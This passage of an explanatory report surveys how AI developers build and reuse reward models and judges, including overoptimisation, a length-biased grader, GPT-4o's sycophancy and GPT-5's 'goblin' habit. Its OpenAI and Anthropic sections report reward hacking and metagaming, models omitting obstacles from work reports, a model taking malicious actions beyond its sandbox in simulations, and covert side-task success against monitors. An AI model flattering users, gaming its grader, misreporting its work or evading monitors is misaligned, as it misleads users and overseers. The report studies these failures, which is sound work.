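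Benchmark scores predicted these results well, with a correlation of 0.87, but were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Reward models that matched the policy and scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Mismatched starting checkpoints still gave poor results when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

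Picking from 16 answers is probably easier because the policy has already generated them and can't move towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. An old reward model may therefore be good enough to select fine-tuning examples for a new model, as Qwen's did for its mathematics models, but not to train that model directly.

Rufus-Air complicates the advice to copy a reward model's recipe rather than its checkpoint. Its chat scores rose even though its policy started from a GLM model and its reward model from Qwen3. *RewardBench 2* covered only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, and averaged scores over nine varied tasks. Amazon used a much larger policy and chose prompts the reward model could handle, and its gains were in chat. A mismatch between starting models may matter less under those conditions, but Amazon didn't train a matched reward model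 for comparison.

### Trained graders and off-the-shelf judges

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether training a judge before using it as a grader helps. They used Qwen3 models throughout and had the policies write short stories, a task with no correct answer.

They first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the one with more votes as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used the reference judge to label other pairs and trained two kinds of smaller judge on those labels. An "answer-only" judge names the better story, while a "thinking" judge reasons before it decides. During its training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a small judge picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy. The reference judge later compared stories from different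 points in training, and they converted the results into Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss.

With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained against the answer-only judge peaked at a score of 961 when the judge had itself been trained, and at 476 when the judge was used off the shelf. At that gap, the first policy's stories would beat the second's in about 94% of comparisons.

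With thinking judges, the policy using the trained judge peaked at a rating of 803, and the policy using the off-the-shelf judge peaked at 542. The first policy's rating then fell from its peak at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating by its own judge kept rising, from 1,808 to 1,972. This is the overoptimisation pattern that Gao and colleagues described. At step 460, the policy using the off-the-shelf judge led by 542 to 501, but this is weak evidence for using an untrained judge, because ten steps earlier it had trailed by 414 to 577.

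The most accurate judge wasn't the best one to train against. Thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often on a fixed test set, but answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Similarly, during the training of a single thinking judge, an intermediate version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

These results depend heavily on the reference judge, an answer-only Qwen3 model that may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. Raychev and colleagues had another Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred those from the answer-only judges' policies 42 times, an inconclusive result. Highly rated policies could also write repetitively. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

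Policy size may matter most to a developer thinking of reusing a grader. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, as NVIDIA reported of its own models. An old grader could therefore be safe for hundreds of steps with one model and for far fewer with its larger successor. But with the answer-only judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450, so the stopping point depends on the grader as well as the policy. A developer would have to find the new stopping point by testing the new policy's answers with a grader that wasn't used to train it.

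## Moonshot and MiniMax: graders adjusted while the policy trains

Amazon changed its prompts and penalties to work around errors in its borrowed reward model, whereas two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, adjusted the grader itself during training. Moonshot updated the grader for its Kimi K2 model continuously, while MiniMax adjusted its grader when the policy began exploiting it by writing longer answers. Either way, the developer finishes training with a different grader from the one it started with and must decide which version, if any, to use for the next model.

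### Kimi K2: a critic that learns from checked answers

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot scored its mathematics and code with verifiers, and its creative writing and other open-ended answers with a "critic", which is K2 itself trained to judge. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the process roughly as follows:

1. During SFT, Moonshot teaches K2 to judge answers, using public and in-house preference data.
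2. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
3. The critic compares the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
4. The ranking supplies the reward, and the update makes the better-ranked answers more probable.
5. The policy also answers prompts that verifiers can check. Moonshot uses these answers and their results to keep updating the critic.

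Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and three are right. That makes 15 pairs with one right and one wrong solution, and the verifier's results can show when the critic prefers the wrong one. Moonshot doesn't say whether it trains the critic on pairs like these, and it describes how often it trains the critic only as "continuously". It also doesn't say whether the policy and the critic share one set of weights, as they do in DeepSeek-V4.

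The fresh data is on-policy and costs little because people don't have to label it. It covers only tasks whose answers can be checked, but Moonshot expects the critic to apply what it learns from them to subjective tasks.

Training a critic on marked mathematics problems may help it spot factual errors and faulty reasoning in an essay, but it is harder to see how this would teach it which of two poems is better. DeepSeek's R1 was a stronger reasoner than V3 but a worse judge overall, so skill at reasoning doesn't always carry over to judging. Moonshot's account doesn't compare an updated critic with a frozen one.

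On 17 July 2025, the finished model ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 user votes. A critic that favored worse responses would probably have lowered that ranking, but the ranking can't show whether updating the critic helped.

### From a ranking to an update

Moonshot trains the policy by minimising the average of

(r − r̄ − τ log(π/π_old))²,

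where r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward for that prompt, π and π_old are the answer's probabilities under the new and previous policies, and τ controls how far the policy moves. The square is zero when π/π_old = exp((r − r̄)/τ). With an invented τ of 2, training pushes an answer one point above average towards 1.65 times its old probability, and an answer one point below towards 0.61 times.

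As with DeepSeek-V4's self-grading, the update stays the same if the critic raises every score equally, but it reverses direction if the critic switches which answer it ranks higher. Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts the critic's rankings into values of r.

### The rubrics

Moonshot describes updates to the critic's weights but doesn't describe any to its rubrics, which come in three groups. The core rubrics call for clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. The prescriptive rubrics target reward hacking. They forbid opening with praise for the user or the question, and they forbid explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team wrote the third group for particular kinds of prompts.

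The effect of the rubrics could change even if their text stayed the same. Moonshot made some rubrics mandatory but let the critic weigh the others against its own "internal priors". As the critic's parameters change, it may give more importance to brevity, for example, and less to conversation.

Moonshot also reports that, as a side effect, the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. It attributes this partly to prescriptive rules against disclaimers and hedging. The two prescriptive rules it prints don't mention hedging, so either the list is incomplete or the critic applies the rule against self-justification very broadly.

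Updating the critic on checked answers probably wouldn't fix this. A verifier that compares final answers scores "12" and "probably 12" the same, so the critic can't learn from those scores that caution can be valuable. A fix would require rewriting the rubric, and Moonshot says a future version may handle uncertainty better.

K2 also had more specialised graders. Moonshot trained one judge to find sentences that made factual claims the context didn't support. For complex instructions, it added a check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Moonshot describes continuous updates only for the critic.

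### Kimi K2.5: more graders and an older checker

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) presents its GenRMs as an extension of K2's self-critique. Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing K2's pre-training on text and images. It then used GenRMs to judge chat as well as coding agents, search agents and the documents or designs they produced. Where a verifier had already scored the result, the GenRMs added a finer judgment of quality.

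Moonshot doesn't say in its account of post-training whether these GenRMs started from K2's critic, a K2.5 checkpoint or something else. It also doesn't say whether it kept updating them on checked answers.

Moonshot did change the criteria, now using several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks so that the policy couldn't overfit to a single one. The qualities it lists include the look of generated work, which K2's core rubrics don't cover. The list gives only examples and doesn't mention handling uncertainty.

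In one explicit case of reuse, Moonshot generated complex visual puzzles for K2.5 and had the finished Kimi K2 check the answers. K2 cannot process images, so it presumably compared K2.5's written answers with known solutions, much as Qwen2.5 did for Qwen3. K2 also wrote some of K2.5's SFT examples, as Kimi K1.5 had done for K2. Habits that K2's critic rewarded could have reached K2.5 through these examples even if Moonshot had discarded the critic.

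### Rewards that change on a schedule

K2.5 had two other rewards that changed during training, both by formula. One taught the model to divide work among several copies of itself, called subagents. The reward was

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf,

where r_parallel rewards starting subagents, r_finish rewards subtasks they complete, and r_perf scores the final result. Without the first term, the model tended to do everything alone. With only that bonus, it could start many subagents that had nothing useful to do, which is why Moonshot added the second term. It then reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end only the result counted.

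The other reward controlled length. Moonshot had found that models trained under a strict limit couldn't make good use of longer reasoning later. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two phases. In the first, if the model already solves a problem often enough, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a token budget. In the second, the budget doesn't apply. If the budget is 10,000 tokens and the model usually solves the problem, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns nothing in the first phase and the full reward in the second.

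Toggle shortened the output of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, by 25–30% with almost no loss in performance. Moonshot sets each problem's budget once, from the lengths of correct answers at the start of training. Because those lengths come from one model, a developer would presumably need to estimate the budget again for the next model.

### K2.6 and K3

Moonshot's use of graders is harder to trace after K2.5. Moonshot had released the weights of K2.6 by the end of April 2026, and a launch post from Kimi described the model's coding and agent skills. Kili Technology (2026), a data company, wrote that no dedicated technical report existed as of 22 April. NVIDIA's model page lists a "Kimi K2.6 Technical Report" among its references, but it is unclear whether this is a separate document. According to Kili Technology, K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, which would make it easy to reuse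 K2.5's graders but isn't evidence that Moonshot did.

*Kimi K3* (July 2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Its abstract mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but doesn't name a grader. A summary by the newsletter arxiviq, also titled *Kimi K3*, adds that Moonshot trained separate specialists, then combined them through on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek did for V4. The summary doesn't identify what graded the specialists.

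Size would have been one reason to replace K2's critic. A critic as large as K2 would use less than a third as many parameters per token as K3. NVIDIA avoided a smaller gap than that when it built a new GenRM for Ultra.

### MiniMax-M1: a grader that liked long answers

MiniMax released its reasoning model M1 in June 2025, a month before K2. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), reinforcement learning began with tasks that rules could check, and MiniMax gradually mixed in 25,000 general tasks scored by a GenRM.

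For general tasks with a right answer that could be worded in many ways, the GenRM compared the policy's answer with the correct one on a five-grade scale. For tasks without a right answer, it compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave 1 if the policy's was better, 0 if they were similar and −1 if it was worse.

MiniMax tested the GenRM on human-labelled examples and on how well it picked the best of several answers. For example, if at least one of eight answers is right for 80% of questions, but the GenRM picks a right one for only 70%, it has missed a right answer on 10% of questions.

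Despite these tests, the GenRM preferred longer answers to shorter ones that may have been better, whatever the quality of the reasoning. MiniMax doesn't explain where the preference came from. An earlier paper, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and found that scores rose strongly with length. Gao and colleagues' explanation, that longer answers often win in the training pairs, could apply to M1's GenRM too.

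The reference answers may have made the length problem worse. MiniMax collected candidates from several models and used the trained GenRM to pick the best through a Swiss-style tournament, which usually pairs candidates with similar records. A GenRM that favours length would tend to pick long references, and the policy might then have to write even longer answers to beat them.

### Detecting and correcting the bias

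MiniMax first tried to fix the GenRM before using it. It varied the length, source and quality of the training answers, added examples designed to fool the GenRM, and changed its architecture. These measures often didn't stop the bias from appearing during reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that a fixed test doesn't include the new kinds of answer a policy produces in training.

MiniMax therefore monitored the policy during training for answers that were getting longer and earning higher GenRM scores without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. As an invented example, suppose the average answer doubles from 800 words to 1,600 and the GenRM's scores rise, but the share of correct answers stays at 55%. This would suggest that the policy is exploiting the GenRM.

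Length alone can't trigger such an alarm, because MiniMax also wanted M1 to think for longer on hard problems. It released two versions, trained with outputs of up to 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. The 80,000-token version scored 86.8 on the logic test ZebraLogic, compared with 80.1 for the other, but both scored 44.7 on MultiChallenge, a test of general assistance. The alarm is also least reliable for creative writing, where the GenRM matters most, because there is no share of correct answers to compare with the GenRM's scores.

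When MiniMax detected the problem, it recalibrated the GenRM immediately. It doesn't describe the recalibration, which could have involved new training data, a new prompt or a correction to the scores. It also doesn't say which metrics triggered a recalibration, how many times this happened, or whether it picked new reference answers afterwards. MiniMax also clipped and normalised the rewards so that extreme scores had less effect on the policy.

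### What passes to the next model

The finished policy is the clearest example of something either developer carried over from one version to the next. The table compares Moonshot's move from K2 to K2.5 with MiniMax's move from the 40,000-token version of M1 to the 80,000-token version. MiniMax's step is smaller because the second version continued the first one's training.

| What could pass on | K2 to K2.5 | M1, 40,000 to 80,000 tokens |
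|---|---|---|
| Grader's weights | Not specified | Not specified |
| Grading criteria | New rubrics for different tasks, unclear whether K2's remained | Not specified |
| Finished policy | Checked visual puzzles and wrote SFT examples | Helped filter out problems that had become too easy |

A developer that updates its grader throughout training has no obvious version to reuse for the next policy. The final version has adapted to a policy near the end of its training, while the next policy starts again from SFT and may write quite differently. To train a new grader on the pooled data, an approach supported by Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the developer would need to keep the data from every update.

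Moonshot would lose less than MiniMax by training a new grader from scratch. A new Kimi model can answer the same mathematics problems, and the verifiers will produce fresh training data for a new critic. MiniMax learned that its GenRM favored long answers by watching a policy exploit that bias. If it trained a new GenRM on the original data, without whatever it changed in the recalibrations, the bias could return and go unnoticed until the next policy exploited it.

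## OpenAI: what two published failures reveal about its reward signals

MiniMax noticed its grader's bias during training, but OpenAI has described two cases in which a fault in its rewards reached the public. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT's users, and from late 2025 several GPT-5 models mentioned goblins unusually often. OpenAI doesn't describe the graders in either account, but the goblin case shows how a mistake in one model's reward can affect the next model.

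OpenAI usually writes about *reward signals*, meaning any scores that count towards the policy's reward. These could come from a reward model, a judge, a verifier or records of what users liked.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early reward model that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Forty contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked outputs from OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to train the policy against it.

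A developer can repeat these steps with new comparisons, as Meta later did for Llama 2. But most of OpenAI's comparisons were of answers from policies trained only with SFT, and fewer came from policies trained with PPO. The reward model therefore learned less about the kind of answer it had to score late in training.

Prompts also linked one version to the next, since most came from people trying an earlier InstructGPT model on OpenAI's website. Contractors had to write prompts for the first models, because people rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3.

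Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Contractors who hadn't supplied any training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the reward model had learned more than the quirks of the people who labelled its data. But reinforcement learning made the models worse at some public language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI greatly reduced this loss by mixing updates on pre-training text into the reinforcement learning.

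### A new reward signal for GPT-4o

By 2025 OpenAI was combining reward signals from many sources. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions these signals address, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice and weighting of signals shape the finished model. OpenAI says it is always experimenting with new signals, "but each one has its quirks".

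In less than a year after launch, OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness under the same name, each with new post-training. OpenAI often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them in one model. A list of model names would therefore miss most of the times OpenAI could have changed its rewards.

The update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 changed how the company used user feedback, memory and newer data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

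OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each reward signal gets or how it combines them, but an invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user approval scores them 0.4 and 0.9. Two proposed changes would each give user approval 20% of the total weight. With either change alone, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.58. With both, user approval has 40% of the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66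 to 0.64.

The primary grader gives the same scores throughout this example. A developer can keep a good grader and still lose most of its benefit by adding others. For GPT-4o, the established signal was the one that discouraged flattery, so updating the reward signals made the overall reward worse.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, gives a slightly different explanation. It says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also presents thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of OpenAI's usual approach, whereas the later post describes the reward signal as new in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback differently, for example to select training data, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

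Meta had a similar problem when it rewarded its assistant for heart emojis and the assistant learned to say goodbye early.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the model. A model trained on thumbs-up feedback should do well on a test that counts it, so that part of the A/B tests was a poor check on the new reward. Amazon had the same problem when it tracked Rufus-Air's progress with the reward model it was using for training.

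The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off, although their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It released the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt on the Sunday after the launch and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o the next day. Most of the lasting changes it announced affect how it decides whether to launch a model. Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even if the A/B results are good. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests, gave hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional trial phase for some models.

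In the shorter post, OpenAI promised to refine its "core training techniques" and to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. OpenAI doesn't say in either post whether it removed the thumbs-up signal, reduced its weight or replaced it. Restoring the old model fixed the problem for users, but it doesn't show which rewards OpenAI used for the next update.

### A personality reward that favoured goblins

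A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a much less serious fault that lasted far longer. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overly familiar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

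The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that many of the mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses.

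The Nerdy instructions explained part of the habit, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

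OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. Even then, a fair coin would give at least 16 heads in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time, so the tendency is unlikely to be chance if the datasets are independent.

It is less certain that the reward favoured the words themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "small problem" in an answer and scoring it again, but it doesn't report doing so. Either way, training on the reward would have made mentions of goblins more common.

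OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if they went from 2 to 6 per thousand Nerdy answers, they might go from 0.02 to 0.06 per thousand ordinary ones. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a reward applied only to certain prompts can also change the answers to others.

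### Two routes to the next model

A grader's mistake can reach a later model if the developer reuses the reward, or through the training data even if the developer has removed the grader. OpenAI describes the second route as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain the word "goblin". The policy starts to use the word more often, OpenAI uses some of the policy's outputs as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, and training on them strengthens the habit.

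OpenAI says developers may also reuse such outputs in preference data. A new reward model trained on that data could learn to favour goblins too, so replacing the old one wouldn't necessarily remove the bias.

The table sets out the evidence for each route.

| Version | Same reward used again | Old outputs used as training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Plausible, since OpenAI blames the Nerdy reward for a habit it first measured in this model | No specific evidence |
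| GPT-5.4 | Likely, since most uses of "goblin" came from Nerdy and the reward favoured creature words | Possible through the feedback loop, but no specific evidence |
| GPT-5.5 | Possible, since training started before OpenAI found the cause | Likely, since OpenAI found many examples with creature words in the SFT data |

The case for GPT-5.4 is good but incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't name the model whose training outputs it analysed. It also doesn't say when it first used the Nerdy reward, so GPT-5.1's goblins could have had another cause. OpenAI says the pattern may have begun before GPT-5.1.

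GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that old outputs can pass a habit to a newer model. It used creature words more often than GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI searched its SFT data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This doesn't rule out the reward as a cause. OpenAI could have trained GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy instructions and reward even though the model launched without that personality. OpenAI also doesn't say which model wrote the SFT examples, or whether each new version started from the weights of an earlier one. If new versions did start that way, they could have inherited the habit through those weights, even if neither the reward nor the data contributed.

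OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. It had also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. These changes were sensible for the product, but any later fall in goblin mentions won't show which route, the reward or the training data, mattered more. OpenAI could test this by training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with the old reward and filtered data, the other with unfiltered data and no Nerdy reward.

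The corrections came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed the model's mentions of goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

Filtering by word also works only for habits someone has noticed. If the reward also favoured a certain kind of joke, examples of it could remain in the data. A record of which graders scored each stored output would let OpenAI find everything the faulty reward might have influenced, not just the outputs that mention creatures. Meta and NVIDIA have also used answers chosen by older graders as training examples, and their models could have picked up similar habits that are harder to notice than frequent mentions of goblins.

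OpenAI's account leaves out most of the grader's lineage:

- It doesn't say whether the reward came from a trained reward model, a judge with a prompt or some other grader.
- It doesn't identify the grader's starting checkpoint, preference data or rubric.
- It doesn't list the versions that the grader scored, or say whether OpenAI retrained it between them.
- It doesn't give the weight of the Nerdy reward compared with OpenAI's other signals.

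The missing information about the grader affects what others can learn from the case. If the grader was a judge, one line about playful language in its rubric might have caused the problem, and editing that line might have fixed it. If it was a trained reward model, the cause could have been a few hundred labelled pairs that happened to contain creatures. OpenAI says the investigation produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, but it doesn't say whether it now checks its reward signals for such preferences before using them.

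### What the system cards say about graders

OpenAI publishes system cards, which report on safety tests of its models. The graders mentioned in these cards are often the ones that score tests. The card for GPT-5.2, for instance, attributes some of the model's errors on a misuse-resistance test to "grader issues".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that test graders change over time, so scores from different cards may not be comparable. It also corrects for answer length on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the rubric's criteria. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. A rubric used as a training reward could encourage longer answers for the same reason, but OpenAI doesn't say, when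 explaining this correction, whether it applies a similar one in training.

The card's section on data and training says that reinforcement learning teaches models to refine their thinking and recognise their mistakes. It doesn't say what scores the outputs, but other parts of the card give some information about grading in training.

OpenAI's most relevant statement is that its alignment improvements for Astra extended to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The statement doesn't specify whether OpenAI changed the weights, the rubrics, the kind of grader or just how it combined the scores.

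Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. However, OpenAI had also changed the pre-training data and other parts of training, so it is unclear how much the new grading contributed.

OpenAI also says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but its description of the penalty doesn't specify what detects them. OpenAI tested whether this training carried over to new situations by giving the models very difficult hacking exercises with a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none.

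A less reassuring test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet. Even so, the penalty in training evidently didn't always prevent such actions.

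### Grading the reasoning

OpenAI also writes in the Astra card that it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures". In other words, it believes its training rewards did little or no direct scoring of the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers. By contrast, DeepSeek's safety reward model for R1 scored the reasoning as well as the answer.

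The choice matters because OpenAI reads the reasoning to detect misbehaviour. If a grader penalised suspicious thoughts, the policy could score higher by omitting them without changing its behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This ability increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

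Even when the reasoning isn't graded directly, a reward for the answer can change it, just as a reward for Nerdy answers changed ordinary ones. OpenAI doesn't claim that this effect explains Astra's greater control.

Policies also increasingly reason about how their tasks are rewarded, graded or supervised. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and has found that it increased during some of the reinforcement learning for o3 and newer models. According to the Astra card, metagaming again rose slightly during training, by amounts that varied between datasets. A policy that reasons about its grader is closer to deliberately manipulating it than Gao and colleagues' small policies were, although such reasoning isn't itself exploitation.

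OpenAI used older models to check Astra: GPT-5.4 Thinking to detect certain kinds of metagaming, and GPT-5.6 Sol as a monitor in other tests. It also monitors Astra's training runs. If OpenAI used these monitors' verdicts as rewards or penalties, the monitors would become graders, and training would reward the policy for evading them. OpenAI doesn't describe using them this way.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

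OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), like the previous one, has a section on the model's data and training. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

A training reward could cause this kind of omission. If a grader reads only the final report, a model that admits it couldn't run the tests may score lower than one that doesn't mention it. But new data or a change in the tasks could have the same effect, so the test result alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

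The card also describes a deliberate version of what happened with the goblins. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model working on AI research could generate unsuitable training data or alter evaluation results. If nobody noticed, this could weaken the safety measures for later models. The passage doesn't mention training graders, but a model that helps write rubrics or label preference data would have a similar opportunity to influence its successors.

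The day after publishing the card, OpenAI described its wider safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. Checks of a model's behaviour can reveal a faulty grader, but only after the policy has started to learn from it. By then, some of the policy's outputs may already be in the training data for the next model.

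## Anthropic, Google and xAI: what they publish and what the rules require

OpenAI described two faults in its rewards but not the graders that produced those rewards. Anthropic has likewise reported errors in the rewards used to train named models but has said little about how it builds its graders. Google has named the kinds of data it uses in post-training, and xAI has named a kind of grader.

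| Company | Stated for recent models | Stated only for older models | What these statements don't identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Preference models scored some outputs in training, and people still compare answers | Weekly retraining of preference models, in 2022 | What the current preference models started from, and whether any scored more than one release |
| Google | Human-preference and reinforcement learning data for Gemma 4 | The same kinds of data for Gemini 3 Pro | What scored the answers |
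| xAI | Sources of pre-training data for Grok 4.2 | Reasoning models served as reward models for Grok 4.1 | Which models did the scoring, and whether xAI used them again |

### Anthropic's weekly cycle in 2022

Anthropic calls its reward models preference models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which Anthropic updated both the preference models and the policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. It reports that this efficiently improved the data and the models. Meta described its weekly batches for Llama 2 a year later.

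They also found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The preference model supplied that reward, so the relation doesn't measure whether people still agreed with the scores.

The weekly cycle was used in one research project more than four years ago. It doesn't establish how often Anthropic retrains its preference models today, or whether the company has ever reused one for the next Claude release.

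Anthropic also developed constitutional AI, which DeepSeek later followed for V3's votes. The method's written principles are part of the grader's lineage, along with the data and weights.

### What the system cards say about training

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The training section says post-training aimed to make the model behave according to the values in Claude's constitution, a public document. It doesn't mention a reward model, judge or verifier, or say whether any grader uses the constitution's text.

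According to the next section, Anthropic works with data companies whose workers help with "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic therefore still collects human choices between answers. It could use them to train a preference model, train the policy directly or test finished models, but the section doesn't specify which.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the new card's training summary does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones. A summary that leaves out the graders would read the same whether Anthropic had kept them or replaced them all. DeepLearning.AI's June article *Behold Mythos!* listed the training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

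Anthropic discloses more when it assesses whether training could have made a model misaligned, because it then looks for rewards that encouraged bad behaviour.

### Reasoning that reached the graders

The most specific disclosure about Anthropic's current graders is in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview. It reports a technical error that exposed the model's chain of thought to the code that calculated its rewards. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems.

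The code that saw the reasoning included preference models "in some cases." This confirms that Anthropic still used preference models in reinforcement learning for a 2026 model. Readers could not have learned this from the general description of training in the September card.

The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so all three models seem to have shared some part of their training set-up. This is the closest Anthropic's account comes to documenting reuse, but the shared part may have been only the software that passes a model's output to its graders, not the preference models.

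The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists earlier cases. Opus 4.6 had already been affected by another error of this kind, in far fewer episodes and mostly near the end of training, and graders had also seen Opus 4's reasoning. The post argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

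Anthropic thinks the later error could plausibly have affected Mythos Preview's ability to hide its reasoning or keep secrets, but doesn't know whether it did. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, up from about zero for earlier models.

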